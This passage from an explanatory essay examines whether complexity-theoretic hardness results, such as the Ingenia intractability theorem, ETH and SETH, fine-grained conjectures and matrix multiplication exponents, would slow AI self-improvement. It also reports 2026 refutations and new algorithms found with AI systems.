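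Their thought experiment concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who learns from examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation s, written as a string of n bits, with something that a person might do in it. The situations and behaviours come from a distribution called D. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that a person might show in situation s. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than K bits, for which

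Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The left-hand side is the probability that A does something human-like in a random situation. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of a program that picks behaviours at random. The margin ε(n) may be tiny and shrink as situations get more complex, though no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. With n = 1,000 and d = 2, for example, beating random choice by one in a million would be enough.

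The other conditions also make Ingenia's task easier. The data contain no errors or bias, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. A suitable program is certain to exist, and Ingenia only has to find it with non-negligible probability. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that real engineers face a harder task, so a proof that Ingenia's task is intractable would apply to theirs as well.

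The proof uses Hirahara's result. Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. One could give it the labelled strings from Hirahara's problem, with each string as a situation and its label as the behaviour, and set K equal to k. One could then run the method many times and test each resulting program on fresh examples. If some small program labels every string correctly, the method will very probably produce at least one program that beats a coin toss. If no small program beats a coin toss, the method cannot produce one. The test would therefore quickly tell the two cases apart, which Hirahara proved to be intractable. So no such method exists, on the usual assumption that NP has no fast randomised algorithms.

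Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the argument uses D in two senses. D is the distribution of human behaviour in the description of Ingenia's task, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample quickly. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn all such distributions, which theorists had long known in broad terms. Whether human behaviour is one of the hard distributions remains open.

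Guerzhoy tests the proof by substituting other tasks. If "human behaviour" is replaced by "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs, the same steps would show that no network can learn to classify those photographs, which networks had been doing since 2012. The steps would also show that no network can learn to decide whether the average brightness of an image is below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, a task that takes one line of code.

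The objection is correct, because the formal problem contains no condition that ties D to people. For example, the situation could be the opening words of an English sentence and the behaviour could be the next word. "The" fits after many more openings than the average dictionary word does, so a program that always answers "the" beats random choice, and its advantage does not vanish as the openings get longer. This trivial program meets the standard that is intractable according to the theorem, and it does so on real human behaviour, so the hardness must come from other distributions.

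Guerzhoy also considers a possible defence of the proof, that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, so human behaviour might include the hard distributions. If the data include the written working, learning may become much easier. If they leave out something essential, such as the secret key a person used to encrypt a message, no learner could predict the result, but nobody would count that as a failure to reach human level. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour precisely and show that an important part of it is hard to learn. The proof would also have to cover learning methods designed for their subject, such as networks designed for images.

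The authors have since repeated their conclusion. Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, an article about a 2026 paper by van Rooij and Guest, quotes van Rooij as saying that even with astronomical resources, companies "won't even be able to get close" to human-level cognition. The article does not mention Guerzhoy's objection, which had already appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem.

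*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) adds an argument from evolution. A physical process on Earth produced beings with human-level language. If producing such beings were intractable unless P equals NP, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. The argument is weaker against the Ingenia theorem, because evolution did not learn from samples of human behaviour, but it does make it harder to believe that no feasible process can reach human-level ability.

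Even a repaired theorem would cover only part of the self-improvement loop, because AI research does not require a system to act like a person in every situation. For example, a program that trains a model twice as fast is an improvement whether or not a human would have written it.

### Finding a better system

These hardness theorems are about finding the lowest possible error, the smallest program, or a method that works on every distribution. The self-improvement loop only has to find a system better than the current one. A scheduling problem shows how different these tasks can be.

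Suppose five computing jobs take 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 hours, and two identical computers have to finish them as early as possible. With many jobs of arbitrary lengths, finding the best schedule is NP-hard. Here there are only 2⁵ = 32 ways to assign the jobs, so it is possible to count them all:

| Finishing time | Assignments with this time | Assignments that are better |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 2 | 30 |
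| 10 hours | 6 | 24 |
| 9 hours | 4 | 20 |
| 8 hours | 6 | 14 |
| 7 hours | 12 | 2 |
| 6 hours | 2 | 0 |

If one computer has all the jobs, 30 of the 32 assignments are better, and moving any single job to the other computer helps. When the jobs take 7 hours to finish, only two assignments are better. One computer has jobs of 3, 2 and 2 hours, and the other has jobs of 3 and 2. Moving a 2-hour job from the first computer gives the other 7 hours of work, and moving the 3-hour job gives it 8. Improving on 7 hours requires changing at least two jobs at once, such as by swapping the first computer's 3-hour job for the other's 2-hour job.

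Random guessing follows the same pattern on any problem. If one candidate in a thousand is better than the present one, finding an improvement takes about a thousand guesses. Over a million guesses, assuming no ties, the expected number that beat every earlier guess (counting the first) is the sum of the first million terms of Yampolskiy's series, about 14.4. About 7.5 of these come in the first thousand guesses, and only 6.9 in the other 999,000. Researchers who learn from earlier attempts should do better.

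Finding an improvement can be as hard as finding the best answer. In a 3-SAT formula with 500 clauses, one assignment is better than another if it makes more clauses true. Each improvement adds at least one true clause, so a fast method that found a better assignment whenever one existed would reach the best assignment within 500 repetitions and thereby solve 3-SAT. Guaranteeing an improvement whenever one exists is therefore NP-hard too. A self-improvement loop can do without that guarantee as long as improvements remain common enough to find.

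On some problems, scores don't show partial progress. In parity learning, a secret set of positions in a 100-bit string determines the label, which is 1 if those positions contain an odd number of 1s. A guess that is wrong about only one position agrees with the labels on exactly half of all strings, no more than a completely wrong guess. The online essay *The subset parity learning problem* compares a closely related situation to a box that displays "warmer" or "colder" almost entirely at random. A search that relies on scores alone could have to try up to 2¹⁰⁰ sets. But if the labels contain no errors, a better method avoids this search. Each example is a linear equation about the secret set, and slightly more than a hundred examples are usually enough to solve for it in about a million steps.

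AI research has so far looked more like scheduling than parity learning. Training usually reduces a network's error gradually, and trial and error was enough to speed up the programs in Anthropic's test. Nobody knows how far present systems are from the best possible ones. To support a claim of slow progress, a complexity argument would have to show that better systems are already rare, or soon will be, and that no improvement in search methods will make up for this, but a proof that the best system is hard to find shows neither.

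## Check what the hardness result rests on

Even a hardness theorem about the right problem may depend on an unproved assumption. Unconditional lower bounds need no such assumption. NP-hardness results rule out polynomial-time algorithms only if P differs from NP. Other lower bounds need a stronger conjecture, usually because they give a specific running time instead of only ruling out polynomial ones. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems refuted several of these stronger conjectures, so an argument for a complexity barrier may now cite a theorem whose assumption is false.

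### Lower bounds that need no assumption

The basic unconditional result is the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. It shows that computers can solve more problems if they have more time. For example, a computer can solve some problems in about n⁴ steps but not in n².

The proof constructs such a problem. The input is the text of a program, n symbols long. The correct answer is "no" if the program, run on its own text, answers "yes" within n² steps, and "yes" otherwise. Simulating the program step by step takes longer than running it, but n⁴ steps are enough to find the answer for large n. If some program Q solved the problem within n² steps, then Q, given its own text, would have to answer "yes" exactly when it did not answer "yes", which is impossible.

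This problem is artificial, but reductions can transfer its hardness to more natural ones. A problem is complete for exponential time if it can be solved in exponential time and every other problem solvable in exponential time reduces to it. The hierarchy theorem implies that no such problem is in P. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that deciding who wins from a given chess position on an n × n board, with perfect play, is one of these problems. No future discovery can make this fast on large boards. But as with Go, a program only has to beat its opponents, and the real board is 8 × 8.

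Few problems of practical interest have unconditional lower bounds like this, because the proof has to cover every possible algorithm. The argument about Q works only for problems powerful enough to imitate every fast program and contradict it, and nobody knows how to make a problem in NP do this. Another approach is to count the gates, or simple logical operations, that a circuit needs to solve the problem. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, explains that a circuit of roughly T log T gates can do the work of a program that runs for T steps. So if some problem in NP needed more than a polynomial number of gates, P would differ from NP. But nobody has proved, for any problem in NP, even that the number of gates must grow faster than in proportion to the input's length.

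Fortnow explains on the blog Computational Complexity why it is hard to prove that P differs from NP. One would have to show that neural networks fail to find large cliques whatever their weights, and that every other kind of efficient algorithm fails too.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Most theorists believe that P differs from NP, but this implies little about actual running times. P would still differ from NP if the fastest algorithm for 3-SAT took only n^(log₂ n) steps, which is about 10³⁰ for a thousand variables, compared with about 10³⁰¹ for trying every assignment.

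In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Under ETH, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. If c were 0.1, every ten extra variables would double this minimum.

The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) concerns k-SAT, in which each clause has up to k terms. According to SETH, for every ε > 0 there is some k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)n) steps. As the clauses get longer, any advantage over trying all 2ⁿ assignments disappears. SETH implies ETH, which implies that P differs from NP. The implications do not run the other way, so P may differ from NP even if both hypotheses are false.

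Two companies' AI systems refuted ETH independently. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October 2026, using 14 million tokens of output and no human input. OpenAI announced its own refutation on 26 October, a day before Anthropic posted its paper. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm solves k-SAT with n variables and m clauses, for any fixed k, in time

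(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every positive c. This contradicts ETH, and therefore also SETH, which implies ETH.

Both companies also produced proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound that still refutes ETH. A Lean check doesn't establish that the statement proved is the one people care about, but Stefan Szeider of TU Wien examined OpenAI's statement and confirmed that it is. The theorists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days. In late November Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass added an 18-page proof they describe as elementary and self-contained, as the consultant John D. Cook reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

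### How the new algorithm works

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains the method in the main part of OpenAI's paper. The algorithm counts the assignments that satisfy a formula, and the formula has a solution if the count is at least one. For each assignment, every clause scores 1 if true and 0 if false. The product of these scores is 1 if the assignment satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise, so adding the products over all assignments gives the count. Computing this sum directly takes 2ⁿ rounds for n variables.

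Counting solutions would take less work if the formula split into independent parts. Suppose 100 variables formed two groups of 50 and no clause used variables from both. One could count the solutions for each group separately and multiply the two counts, trying 2 × 2⁵⁰ assignments instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Hard formulas don't split this way because their clauses link the variables too densely.

OpenAI's algorithm gets round this by replacing a single variable in some clauses with a mixture of variables, set by an adjustable number T. At T = 0 the formula is unchanged, and at certain other values it splits into small groups. The total is always a polynomial in T, so the algorithm can compute it at the values where the formula splits and use those results to find the total at T = 0.

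Dias and Lima illustrate this with the formula (a or b) and (b or c), which five of the eight possible assignments satisfy. Both clauses use b, so the formula doesn't split. Now replace b in the second clause with (1 − T)b + Tc. The score of a clause "u or v" is 1 − (1 − u)(1 − v), which also works for values between 0 and 1. The total has two parts:

- If c is true, the second clause always scores 1. Three of the four combinations of a and b satisfy the first clause, so this part is 3.
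- If c is false, the second clause scores 1 − T when b is true and 0 when b is false. There are two assignments with b true, so this part is 2(1 − T).

The total is therefore 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second clause becomes "c or c", and the formula splits into one group containing a and b and another containing only c. These have 3 solutions and 1 solution, so the total is 3 × 1 = 3, which matches 5 − 2T. The slope is −2, so moving from T = 1 to T = 0 raises the total from 3 to 5, the correct count.

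A large formula gives a polynomial of high degree. To reconstruct it, the algorithm needs its value, slope and higher rates of change at many splitting points. These rates of change take a lot of computation because the formula splits only at the exact point, not slightly to either side. The algorithm also can't cut every link at once, so clauses may still depend on a few summaries of other groups, such as how many of a group's variables are true. The algorithm then has to go through every combination of the summaries' values.

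Smaller groups need more summaries, while using fewer summaries or splitting points requires more rates of change. OpenAI's construction balances these quantities so that each group contains a shrinking fraction of the variables as n grows. An appendix proves the slightly better running time given above with another method, which combines small tables of numbers along a network.

*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) describes how the algorithm also rearranges the count by rewriting one large sum as many smaller ones, some added and some subtracted. The algorithm evaluates each smaller sum in whichever order takes the least computation, merges parts of the problem and repeats the procedure.

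### The size at which the algorithm would help

The O in the exponent hides a constant. If this constant were 1 and the logarithms had base 2, the running time would be 2 to the power n × log₂ log₂ n / √log₂ n, ignoring the polynomial factor. The fraction that multiplies n falls very slowly:

| Number of variables | log₂ n | Fraction multiplying n |
|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | 16 | 1.00 |
| 1 million | 19.9 | 0.97 |
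| about 1 billion | 30 | 0.90 |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 100 | 0.66 |
| 2⁵⁶⁰ | 560 | 0.386 |

At 65,536 variables, the new method is no better than trying every assignment. The best earlier algorithm for 3-SAT takes about 1.307ⁿ steps, or 2^(0.386n), so the new method overtakes it only near 2⁵⁶⁰ variables. That is about 4 × 10¹⁶⁸, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, and neither algorithm could finish at that size.

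The real constants are worse. Dias and Lima calculate, using natural logarithms, that the new bound would beat trying every assignment only above about 10¹²⁶ variables if the constant is 3, and only above about 10³⁵¹⁷ if it is 10.

In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used OpenAI's own parameters to calculate the input size at which the algorithm stops being a plain exhaustive search. The version in the appendix is still an exhaustive search below 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. The version in the main text is still one below 2^(10¹⁰) variables. The input size at which a speedup can be proved may be much larger. For formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable, Dias and Lima found that the appendix guarantees a speedup only when variables and clauses together number more than 2^(10⁹).

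Majdoddin estimates that Anthropic's algorithm would overtake the best earlier methods on general 3-SAT at about 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) variables, and his improvements lower this to about 2^(8.6 × 10⁹). He also argues that better constants won't be enough, because he estimates that no algorithm in a broad class that includes Anthropic's can outperform those methods on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

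The refutation therefore changes what theorists can prove without making any actual formula easier to solve. It gives AI no practical gain on hard problems, but people who argue for a complexity barrier can no longer assume ETH.

*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing ETH with a weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. It is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms are consistent with it, because their exponent eventually exceeds n raised to any fixed power below 1. Many old results still hold with a slightly smaller exponent. For the travelling-salesman problem with n cities on a flat map, ETH ruled out running times whose exponent grows more slowly than √n. The Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out exponents of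 n^(½−ε), which is nearly as strong. A claim that relied on ETH can therefore often be rebuilt on the Satisfiability Hypothesis, but that is also unproved.

### Small savings on 3SUM and shortest paths

For problems in P, theorists ask whether a running time of n² or n³ is the best possible. Most of their lower bounds relied on three assumptions. The first was SETH. The second concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and the assumption was that no algorithm could lower that exponent by a fixed amount. The third was the same assumption for all-pairs shortest paths, the problem of finding the shortest distance between every two points in a network, which takes about n³ steps by the textbook method.

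Both are false. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents algorithms that take about n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for shortest paths. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the key algorithm and verified the main results in Lean.

The method depends on reductions that theorists had designed to show that other problems were hard. These reductions turn both problems into computing selected entries in the product of two long, thin matrices. Claude adapted a matrix multiplication method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, leaving out the operations that contribute only to unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other formulas, without success. The faster algorithm came from the right combination of known ideas, after decades without one had looked like good evidence that none existed.

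The savings are tiny. For a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is only 1.6% less than n², before allowing for larger constant factors. The input would need 2¹²⁵⁰ numbers for the number of steps to halve. *Thin matrix products up to D <= N^0.172* (2026) has since lowered the exponents to about 1.9945 and 2.9945, which reduces that input size to about 2¹⁸² numbers. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) gives another algorithm for 3SUM that takes about five pages to explain.

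Theorists had also proved unconditional lower bounds for these problems, but only for restricted types of algorithm. For example, finding shortest paths needs about n³ operations if an algorithm may only add numbers and take minimums. That theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to the new algorithms because they also multiply. A proof of this kind therefore doesn't stop a researcher, human or artificial, who can use other operations.

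More conjectures were refuted in the following weeks. In *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, Fischer (2026) used a long chat with an OpenAI model, and then a Claude model, to refute an assumption about how hard it is to find groups in which every three members are compatible. For groups of four among n candidates, exhaustive search takes about n⁴ steps and the new algorithm takes n^3.99999. Conjectures can also be proved. Khot's Unique Games conjecture was proved in 2026, so results based on it now need only the assumption that P differs from NP.

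These cases are a reason to trust precise running-time conjectures less, especially those that a tiny speedup would refute. They're much weaker evidence against the belief that P differs from NP, because refuting it would take a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT. Here, AI systems also removed supposed barriers that human researchers had failed to remove for decades, though this hasn't yet produced practical speedups.

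### A lower bound for attention

One of the lower bounds that relied on SETH concerns attention, the operation with which most current language models relate the parts of a text to each other. The model divides the text into n tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has three lists of numbers, called its query q, key k and value v. The output for token i is a weighted average of all the values:

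output for i = Σⱼ e^(qᵢ·kⱼ) vⱼ / Σⱼ e^(qᵢ·kⱼ).

The inner product qᵢ·kⱼ measures how well a query matches a key. If there were only two keys, with inner products of 2 and 0, the weights would be about 88% and 12%. Computing the formula directly takes n² inner products, or a trillion for a text of a million tokens.

In 2023 Josh Alman and Zhao Song proved that the time needed to approximate attention depends on the size of the numbers in the queries and keys. If the largest number grows more slowly than √log n, an algorithm can approximate all the outputs in almost linear time. If it grows as fast as a constant times √log n, no algorithm can approximate them accurately in n^(2−δ) steps for any fixed δ > 0, unless SETH is false. The result applies when each query and key has about log n entries.

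The connection between SETH and attention runs through a problem called Orthogonal Vectors. Given two lists of vectors made up of 0s and 1s, the task is to find one vector from each list so that no position contains a 1 in both. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) gives a small example of how to turn a formula into such lists:

(x₁ or y₁) and (not x₁ or y₂) and (x₂ or not y₁)

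One list has a vector for each assignment to the x variables, and the other has a vector for each assignment to the y variables. Each vector has a 1 for every clause that its half of the assignment fails to satisfy. Setting x₁ false and x₂ true leaves only the first clause unsatisfied, so the vector is 100. With y₁ true and y₂ false, the vector is 011. The two vectors have no 1 in the same position, so together the half-assignments satisfy every clause. If y₁ and y₂ are both false, the vector is 110. It shares a 1 with 100 in the first position, because neither half satisfies the first clause.

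A k-SAT formula with n variables gives two lists of N = 2^(n/2) vectors. If an algorithm could solve Orthogonal Vectors in N^1.9 steps, it would solve k-SAT in about 2^(0.95n) steps for every k, contradicting SETH. Attention can help find an orthogonal pair because it gives most weight to the keys with the largest inner products. If one list supplies the queries and the other, with its signs reversed, supplies the keys, an orthogonal pair has an inner product of 0 and all other pairs have negative ones. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026) shows that a single attention computation can find the largest inner product for every query.

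Alman and Song's theorem is still correct, but with the condition "unless SETH is false" it no longer rules anything out. This does not show that attention can be computed quickly. The translation turns formulas into vectors, so a faster algorithm for vectors would give one for formulas, but the reverse does not follow. Chukhin confirms that the new SAT algorithms are not known to speed up Orthogonal Vectors. The lower bound for attention also follows from the still-open conjecture that Orthogonal Vectors needs almost n² steps.

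That conjecture has other support. Brunner and colleagues point out that a version of SETH with no limit on clause length is still open, and the translation above also works for that version if the vectors can be long enough. Chukhin also proved unconditionally that circuits with a fixed number of layers need almost n² gates to solve Orthogonal Vectors, for vectors somewhat longer than log n. As with shortest paths, however, a better algorithm might not fit this restricted model.

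A lower bound that loses its support sometimes turns out to be false. In cluster editing, the goal is to split a network into separate, fully linked groups by adding or removing at most k links. Under ETH, the running time had to grow exponentially with k. After ETH was refuted, *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) showed how to turn any 3-SAT algorithm into one for cluster editing, and the new 3-SAT algorithms yield cluster editing algorithms that beat the old bound. The existing reductions did not give this result, so it needed a new proof. Nobody has found a comparable result for attention.

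Some forms of attention are provably easier to compute. For queries and keys with a fixed number of entries d, Huang and Chen give an algorithm that takes about n^(2−2/(k+1)) steps, where k is d/2 rounded down. This is almost linear for two or three entries and about n^1.5 for six or seven. Language models often use 64 or 128 entries. For 64, the exponent is already 1.94, and the constants also depend on d. But even if exact attention needs almost n² steps, this limits AI progress less than it might seem, because quadratic time is practical at many useful lengths and developers can approximate attention or design models that work differently.

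### What the refutations leave untouched

The refutation of ETH does not weaken the NP-hardness theorems about training small networks and finding short programs. Those theorems assume only that P differs from NP or, in Hirahara's case, that NP has no fast randomised algorithms, and the refutation affects neither assumption.

The new algorithms also don't speed up the travelling-salesman problem, whose best general algorithm takes roughly 2ⁿ steps for n cities. Like every problem in NP, it can be translated into a 3-SAT formula, but the formula has too many variables. Describing a tour means giving each city a position, which takes about log₂ n bits, so a natural translation needs at least n log₂ n variables. For 1,000 cities that is about 10,000 variables. Even with a hidden constant of 1, the new algorithm would take about 2^10,200 steps, compared with 2^1,000 for the existing method. *Monotone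 Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes the same obstacle for several network problems whose solutions have to be connected. A subexponential method for everything in NP would need a 3-SAT algorithm whose exponent is smaller than any fixed power of the number of variables, and the new algorithm's exponent is close to the number of variables.

An argument for slow self-improvement that cites NP-hardness therefore still rests on a credible assumption, while one that cites ETH, SETH or the old conjectures about 3SUM and shortest paths needs a new assumption. Nobody has proved an unconditional lower bound showing that the tasks AI developers actually face are hard enough to slow them down. Resolving whether P equals NP would not settle how hard those tasks are in practice either. Fortnow points out that P might equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use,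 or differ from NP while SAT solvers and neural networks work well on the problems people care about.

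## Work out what the hardness costs at real problem sizes

A hard problem slows researchers down only if the instances they need to solve take too many steps. The number of steps depends on the growth rate, the size of the instance and the constant factors that big-O notation leaves out.

### What a thousandfold increase in computing buys

A computer running at a billion steps a second takes 8.64 × 10¹³ steps in a day. The largest input it can handle in that time is the size n at which the algorithm needs exactly that many steps. An algorithm that takes n² steps can handle n = √(8.64 × 10¹³), or about 9.3 million. One that takes 2ⁿ steps can handle n = log₂(8.64 × 10¹³), or about 46.

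The same equations give the effect of a larger computing budget. If an algorithm takes n^k steps, a budget of B steps allows problems up to size n = B^(1/k), so increasing B a thousandfold multiplies n by 1000^(1/k). If it takes cⁿ steps, the budget allows n = log B / log c, so the same increase adds log 1000 / log c to n, however large n already was.

| Running time | Largest n in a day | With 1,000 times the computing | Gain |
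|---|---|---|---|
| n | 86 trillion | 86,000 trillion | 1,000 times |
| n² | 9.3 million | 294 million | about 32 times |
| n³ | 44,000 | 442,000 | 10 times |
| 2ⁿ | 46 | 56 | about 10 more |
| 1.307ⁿ | about 120 | about 146 | about 26 more |

The sceptic's case rests mainly on the last two rows, which show trial and error for 3-SAT and the best practical bound for it. Extra computing power multiplies n in the first three rows but only adds to it in the last two. If computing power doubled every year, the 2ⁿ algorithm could handle one more variable each year. A billion times as much computing power would take it only from 46 variables to 76. An AI that had to solve such a problem exactly to design its successor would gain very little from more or better chips.

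A better algorithm helps far more than extra computing. With the one-day budget, cutting the running time from 2ⁿ to 1.307ⁿ raises the limit from 46 variables to about 120. Reaching 120 with the 2ⁿ algorithm would take about 10²² times as much computing. The lower base multiplies the limit by log 2 / log 1.307, or about 2.6, at any budget. Replacing a base with its square root would double the limit.

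Small reductions in the base of the exponential, though, add little to the size of problem that can be solved. The subset sum problem is to decide whether some of n given numbers add up to a target. The classic method from the 1970s takes about 2^(0.5n) steps. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results that an OpenAI model produced, lists an algorithm that takes 2^(0.49n). Ignoring constant factors, this algorithm can handle about two more numbers within the one-day budget.

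### Constant factors and crossover sizes

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Branwen argues that careful programming and specialised chips can make a program several orders of magnitude faster, so it can handle inputs several times as large. The table shows that this holds for polynomial running times but not for 2ⁿ, where a thousandfold speedup adds only ten variables.

Branwen also recalls a joke by the computer scientist Alan Perlis that for every polynomial-time algorithm there was an exponential one he would rather run. At n = 1,000, for example, 1.01ⁿ is about 21,000, while n¹⁰ is 10³⁰.

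Constant factors matter most when two algorithms have similar growth rates. Suppose one takes a·n^p steps and the other b·n^q, where q is smaller than p but b is larger than a. The second becomes faster once n exceeds

(b/a)^(1/(p − q)),

which is the crossover size. An algorithm that takes 100n² steps overtakes one that takes n³ steps at n = 100. If the exponents differed by only 0.1, the crossover size would be 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰.

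### Multiplying matrices

Matrix multiplication is a good test of how much exponents matter in practice, because AI systems spend much of their time on it. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. When a layer of a neural network processes many examples at once, it multiplies a matrix of inputs by a matrix of weights. *Compiler-Level Matrix Multiplication Optimization for Deep Learning* (2019) cites a measurement showing that layers that amount to matrix products took 94.7% of the graphics chip's time when AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, classified images.

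The schoolbook method computes each entry of the product from one row of the first matrix and one column of the second. For example, if the first matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and the second has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the top left entry of the product is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19. The whole product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50) and takes eight multiplications. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications, because each of the n² entries needs n of them.

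In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2×2 matrices using seven multiplications instead of the usual eight. Suppose the rows of the first matrix are (a, b) and (c, d), and the rows of the second are (e, f) and (g, h).

| Product | In the example |
|---|---|
| p₁ = (a + d)(e + h) | 5 × 13 = 65 |
| p₂ = (c + d)e | 7 × 5 = 35 |
| p₃ = a(f − h) | 1 × (−2) = −2 |
| p₄ = d(g − e) | 4 × 2 = 8 |
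| p₅ = (a + b)h | 3 × 8 = 24 |
| p₆ = (c − a)(e + f) | 2 × 11 = 22 |
| p₇ = (b − d)(g + h) | (−2) × 15 = −30 |

The four entries are then

- top left: p₁ + p₄ − p₅ + p₇ = 19
- top right: p₃ + p₅ = 22
- bottom left: p₂ + p₄ = 43
- bottom right: p₁ − p₂ + p₃ + p₆ = 50.

For single numbers this isn't worthwhile, because it saves one multiplication but needs 18 additions and subtractions instead of four. Markus Bläser's survey *Fast Matrix Multiplication* (2013) notes that any method with seven multiplications needs at least 15 additions and subtractions.

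Saving one multiplication at the expense of extra additions is more worthwhile when the letters stand for blocks of a larger matrix, because multiplying two large blocks takes far longer than adding them. Strassen's method can then be applied again to each block product, using smaller blocks. Every halving of the size replaces eight products with seven, so the number of multiplications grows as n^(log₂ 7), or about n^2.81. For n = 1,024, ten halvings leave 7¹⁰ multiplications, about 26% of the number in the schoolbook method.

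The crossover size depends on how the programmer uses Strassen's method. If additions are counted as well as multiplications, a program that splits the matrices all the way down to single numbers needs more operations than the schoolbook method at n = 512, but fewer at n = 1,024. A program that splits them once and multiplies the blocks by the schoolbook method needs fewer for any even n above 15. On real chips the crossover is usually higher, because the extra additions move more data in and out of memory. *Improving the Leading Constant of Matrix Multiplication* (Alman and Yu, 2024) notes that programmers do use Strassen's method in practice.

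Most later methods have no practical use because they start from larger blocks, and the constant factor of the standard recursive method grows roughly with the square of the starting size. Alman and Yu give the example of a method that multiplies 12 × 12 matrices with 1,040 multiplications. It lowers the exponent by about 0.01 compared with Strassen's method but makes the constant about (12/2)² = 36 times as large. It therefore becomes faster than Strassen's only when the matrices have roughly 36¹⁰⁰, or 4 × 10¹⁵⁵, rows. This is a rule of thumb, since the exact constant depends on the details of each method.

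### The exponent of 9/4

Theorists had lowered the matrix multiplication exponent to 2.371339 by 2024. In August 2026, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues lowered it to 2.371177 in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*. For matrices with a million rows, the difference would save about 0.2% of the operations if the constant factors stayed the same.

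In October an OpenAI model proved that the matrix multiplication exponent is at most 9/4. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) lists the result as a running time of n^(2.25+ε) steps for any positive ε, with a proof in Lean. OpenAI's proof showed that such algorithms exist without constructing them. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) then gave explicit ones.

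Pass starts from polynomials, which are expressions such as 2 + 5z. Suppose one wants to multiply a polynomial A by each of three others, P, Q and R. Instead of doing three multiplications, multiply A by P − zQ and by Q − zR. Adding z times the second result to the first gives

AP − zAQ + zAQ − z²AR = AP − z²AR.

If AP is short enough not to overlap with z²AR, the algorithm can read off both AP and AR, and then work out AQ. Two multiplications therefore give three products, although the polynomials P − zQ and Q − zR are one term longer than P, Q and R. With c multiplications, for large enough c, the final sum has a gap in the middle. The algorithm uses that gap for part of another product, so c multiplications give c + 2 products.

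Repeating this step in many variables leads to a method for matrices. Its exponent can come as close as one likes to

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

The exponent is about 2.367 for c = 10, already lower than the August record, and about 2.261 for c = 100. When c is large, the two logarithms are close to 3/c and 2/c, so the exponent approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4.

All the repetition makes the constant factors in the algorithm's running time enormous. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic", theorists' word for a method that would outperform others only on inputs far too large to exist. Nobody has found a practical use for it. The new 3-SAT algorithms are also galactic.

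On 24 November OpenAI proved that 9/4 is also the lowest possible exponent. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that many theorists had expected 2. The lower bound doesn't depend on P differing from NP or on any other conjecture, and it applies to an operation central to AI training. It therefore comes closer than most theorems to the kind of barrier sceptics have in mind.

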